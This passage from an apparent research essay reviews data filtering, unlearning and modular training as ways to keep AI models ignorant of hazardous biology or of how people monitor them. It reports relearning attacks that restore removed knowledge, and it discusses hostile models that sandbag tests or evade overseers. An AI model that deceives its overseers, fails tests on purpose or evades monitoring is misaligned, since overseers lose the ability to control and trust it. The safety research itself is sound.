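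This is speculation about systems that nobody has built, and it doesn't count against an AI that is too weak to win. The post accepts that a weaker AI is less likely to succeed, and that a failed rebellion could serve as a warning. Whether weakness is worth having then depends on how much it lowers the chance of a takeover and how much more suffering a takeover by the weaker AI would involve. If weakness cuts the chance from 50% to 5%, expected suffering rises only if such a takeover would involve more than ten times as much suffering. If it cuts the chance only from 50% to 40%, the threshold is 1.25 times.

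So the objection applies mainly to constraints that nearly work, such as a limit that a developer sets slightly too high or relaxes under competitive pressure. The post recommends delaying any failure of alignment until AI is more capable. But a developer who followed this advice by making an untrustworthy AI stronger would give up whatever chance there was that the AI would lose.

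## Models deprived of dangerous knowledge: what the experiments show

Nobody has built the materials designer, but researchers have used data filtering or unlearning to produce language models that know very little about one chosen subject and are otherwise normal. These models are the nearest real counterpart to an AI kept weak in one respect. Most of this research aims to stop criminals from misusing a model, so it provides more evidence about whether the technique removes knowledge than about how a hostile AI would respond.

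### Never learning a subject and merely hiding it

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. To filter this collection, developers choose a subject and build a classifier, a smaller program that scores how closely each document relates to the subject. They remove the documents that score above some threshold and train a model from scratch on the rest. A lower threshold removes more of the text on the subject but also more harmless text.

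Unlearning starts with a finished model. Developers collect examples of the unwanted subject and of other material, then train the model a little further so that its internal processing changes for the first set and stays the same for the second. A common method called RMU pushes the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject towards a random pattern. Unlearning takes far less computing power than training a new model.

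A model that fails questions after unlearning may still hold the answers. Researchers can check by making a model unlearn a set of facts, retraining it on some of them and asking about the rest. If the model has lost the rest, it should still fail those questions. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% for leading methods, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the network. It adds that further training on unrelated tasks can accidentally undo unlearning.

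RMU's developers released it in 2024, along with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that many later studies use. The biology questions cover knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. RMU and similar methods did poorly in later tests. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a model that regained most of its hazardous abilities after training on a handful of unrelated examples. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports tests of several well-known methods, none of which could prevent relearning.

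Models treated with newer methods regain less dangerous knowledge when retrained, at least in small tests. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model treated with an older method answered about 26% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, roughly what guessing would give. After retraining, it answered 63% correctly. A model treated with the new method answered 36% correctly after the same retraining. But the retraining used at most 60 samples, which is very little.

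Researchers can also train a fresh model to imitate the outputs of one that has been through unlearning. The fresh model never learns the dangerous knowledge that remains hidden in the original, but its developers have to pay for a second round of training. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) compares such models with models trained on filtered data, which it treats as the gold standard.

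### Deep Ignorance

The same worry about shallow unlearning motivated the largest public test of filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They left out text on biology topics that might be relevant to weapons.

The filters first flagged every document that contained at least two keywords from a list. The stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the documents used in the main part of training. A second version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final phase of training, which roughly halved the number removed from that phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

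The effect was hard to measure because a model can do well on WMDP without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they presented each answer separately and measured the probability the model assigned to it.

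The filtered models scored no better than chance on the second test. On multiple-choice questions they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but better than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles how a finished model processes a subject. Filtering did not visibly lower scores on tests of other academic subjects, common sense or reading comprehension.

The filtered models' ignorance also lasted longer under further training. They resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, often far fewer. Ordinary training on encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't restore the missing biology knowledge in the filtered models.

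O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the summary of a scientific paper at hand. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Circuit breaking made models worse at using supplied information, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two held up against further training and supplied information used together.

Mixing deliberately false biology documents into the training data produced no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Further training on those documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it made the models more familiar with the vocabulary.

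O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. They expect the main obstacle to restoring the knowledge would be getting good training material, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing would cost less than $100 if suitable material already existed.

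### Anthropic's experiment and the effect of scale

Anthropic reported a similar experiment the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, then trained a new model. It answered 30.8% of WMDP questions correctly, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data, with no significant loss on the harmless tests.

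Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because it counts only the points above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 to 5.8 with filtering. Even the unfiltered model scored close to chance, so the experiment is a weaker test than *Deep Ignorance*. The team also didn't check whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

The paper found that a classifier can do well in tests and still work poorly as a filter. The classifier that best recognised AI-written harmful documents in tests took too much compute to run on everything, so the team used it to recheck what one that needed less had flagged. This two-step filter slightly increased the model's weapons knowledge instead of reducing it, possibly because real documents differ from the test documents.

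Filtering seems to remove more as models get larger. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed individual words and phrases from the training data, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much retraining after filtering as after RMU, a method for removing knowledge from a model that has already been trained.

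Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in protein models trained without viral proteins. But retraining on those proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, at a cost of under $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

Less public evidence exists about the models people actually use. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that leading companies reveal very little about their filtering. OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a study that found one implementation of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss.

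### Building a part that can be removed

The strongest recent results for removing knowledge from a finished model come from preparing for the removal during training. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved part of a 254-million-parameter network for biology, and training on biology articles changed only that part. After training, they set it to zero. Restoring the biology knowledge then took 92 million tokens of retraining, compared with 13 million after the unlearning method RMU. A model trained with their strictest data filter also took exactly 92 million.

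This approach also handles mislabeled documents better than data filtering does. To label huge collections, developers use classifiers that need little compute but make many mistakes. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous biology only at a setting where more than half of what it flags is harmless. The whole network can learn from any document a data filter misses. When part of the network is reserved for biology, unlabeled biology text still mostly changes that part, so deleting the part removes much of that knowledge too.

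*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters. In one experiment, a network had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Training on virology text always updated the virology module but updated the main network only about half the time. Deleting a module produced a model much like one trained on filtered data, and the deleted knowledge was harder to restore than after ordinary unlearning.

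Their retraining test used about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect more retraining to restore some of the knowledge they removed. Developers can also give trusted users access to the version with every module, but like other restricted releases, this doesn't protect against a hostile model.

### The same technique applied to motives

Pretraining data also contains a lot of writing about AI, including film plots in which it turns on people and research on how it might deceive them. Some researchers suspect that a model learns from this writing how an AI is supposed to behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on models of the same size and design as those in *Deep Ignorance*, and used that study's unfiltered model for comparison.

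One new model was trained on data with most discussion of AI removed, which meant replacing about 9% of the training data. Two others were trained on the original data plus AI-written documents equal to about 1% of it, including invented news articles, research papers and stories. One model's documents showed AI behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed it behaving well.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions, each a short scenario with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The added documents described situations like those in the questions based on articles, but none were written for the questions based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

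| Training data | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Choosing at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model only slightly preferred the aligned action, and the model with the bad examples had no clear preference.

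The good examples still made a difference after standard training in helpfulness and safety. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Adding the examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Developers could get most of the benefit by adding them only near the end of pretraining.

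Choosing between two written options is very different from acting well over weeks of work with real tools, and good answers don't prove good motives. Tice and colleagues say that they measured inclinations, not the ability to carry out a harmful plan, and that their models were too weak for more realistic tests.

Other researchers have begun to extend the method. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) applies it to compassion for animals. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) uses larger models and describes documents that teach "facts, rules, or motivations". Developers can therefore use the same kind of training to give a model knowledge or shape its aims.

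### Method, target or result?

Some proposed filters lie between these two groups. Kyle O'Brien, first author on *Deep Ignorance*, wrote in his Shortform that he was studying how much pretraining data discusses the ways people test and control AI, and that he hoped to train models without that knowledge. This would be a capability constraint aimed at a hostile model, since an AI that doesn't know how people monitor it should find it harder to evade them.

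| Project | Method | Target | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter in *Deep Ignorance* | Remove text | Knowledge of hazardous biology | Criminals get no useful help |
| O'Brien's proposed filter | Remove text | Knowledge of how people test and control AI | A hostile model can't evade its overseers |
| Tice and colleagues' filtered model | Remove text | The model's inclinations | The model chooses harmful actions less often |
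| Tice and colleagues' model with good examples | Add text | The model's inclinations | The model chooses harmful actions less often |

A project's method doesn't determine whether it counts as alignment. Three of the four projects remove documents, but people who disagree about what "alignment" means would still want to classify those three differently from one another. Companies also remove text for reasons unrelated to safety, such as filtering out spam.

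Defining alignment by its results fits better with Yudkowsky's broad sense, and all four projects could qualify if they worked. But after standard safety training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. Under this definition, adding those documents was alignment work, even though the team added them to see whether they would make the model worse. Judging a project by its intended result avoids this problem, but it groups a filter for weapons knowledge with an attempt to give an AI good motives.

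The first two projects differ from the last two in what they target, and Christiano's narrow sense of alignment divides them the same way. The target also helps predict which method will work. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works against precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not against general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. In earlier experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with it, possibly because a model has to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. The success of good examples in *Alignment Pretraining* fits this explanation, since many of them showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it.

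It can be hard to separate a filter's effect on what a model can do from its effect on what the model is inclined to do. Chen, Tucker and colleagues propose removing research on how an AI might deceive or sabotage people, and expect that this could make a model both less capable of such behaviour and less inclined to it. Even the filtered model's improvement in *Alignment Pretraining* might partly reflect ignorance, since Tice and colleagues think the model probably knew little about why deception might appeal to an AI.

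An open-book test like the one in *Deep Ignorance* could help separate the two effects. Researchers could give the filtered model the missing research in its prompt. If it then deceives people whenever that would serve a goal, the filter had mainly limited its ability. If it understands the research and still behaves well, the filter probably changed its inclinations. Reading about deception might itself influence the model, so the test would be imperfect.

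Rathi and Radford use "alignment" in yet another way. Under the heading "Filtering for alignment", they include removing stories that might give a model bad motives and removing information that would help it scheme. Both address misalignment rather than misuse. On that usage, O'Brien's proposed filter is alignment research and the filter in *Deep Ignorance* is not, although both only remove knowledge. This agrees with the view that alignment research is research on the alignment problem, whether or not it improves a model's aims.

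### From criminal users to a hostile model

A hostile model could fail a capability test on purpose, but it can't change what its developers left out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a model still lacks the dangerous knowledge after many kinds of tampering, that would support a safety case based on its inability to do harm.

The low cost of retraining also matters less if a company keeps its model to itself, because criminals then have no copy to retrain. It matters more whether the company's own training brings the missing knowledge back. The filtered models resisted ordinary retraining, which is encouraging, but the experiment didn't include the long reinforcement learning that companies now use.

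A bigger problem is that a model can look up the knowledge it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a criminal with a search tool could find the same information without the model, so a model that has to search for it gives the criminal little extra help. That reasoning doesn't apply if the model itself has hostile aims, so its developers would need containment as well. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also warns against relying on filtering alone, though it rates filtering among the most durable defences available.

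A capable model might also infer the knowledge left out of its training data, as Bostrom feared. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from occasional snippets in its English training documents. Roland and colleagues trained a model on children's stories, leaving out those about deadlines. It could still predict deadline stories as well as a model trained on all the stories could 65% of the way through its training.

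When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from their protein model's training data, the model got worse mainly at those families, so it hadn't learned much about them from the rest. But none of the models in these experiments is nearly as capable as a leading AI. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend in favour of filtering could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

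Skills are harder to leave out of a model than facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Breaking into computers and defending them require much of the same knowledge, so a filter that removed one ability would probably damage the other.

Deception and planning would be even harder to remove. People deceive one another in novels, histories, court reports and accounts of card games, and a model trained without any of these would understand very little about people. Planning appears in recipes, computer programs and mathematical proofs, and developers deliberately strengthen it after pretraining. These experiments removed biology, medicine and other subjects, but none produced an AI too inept to deceive anyone, as in Bensinger's example, or unable to follow a long plan.
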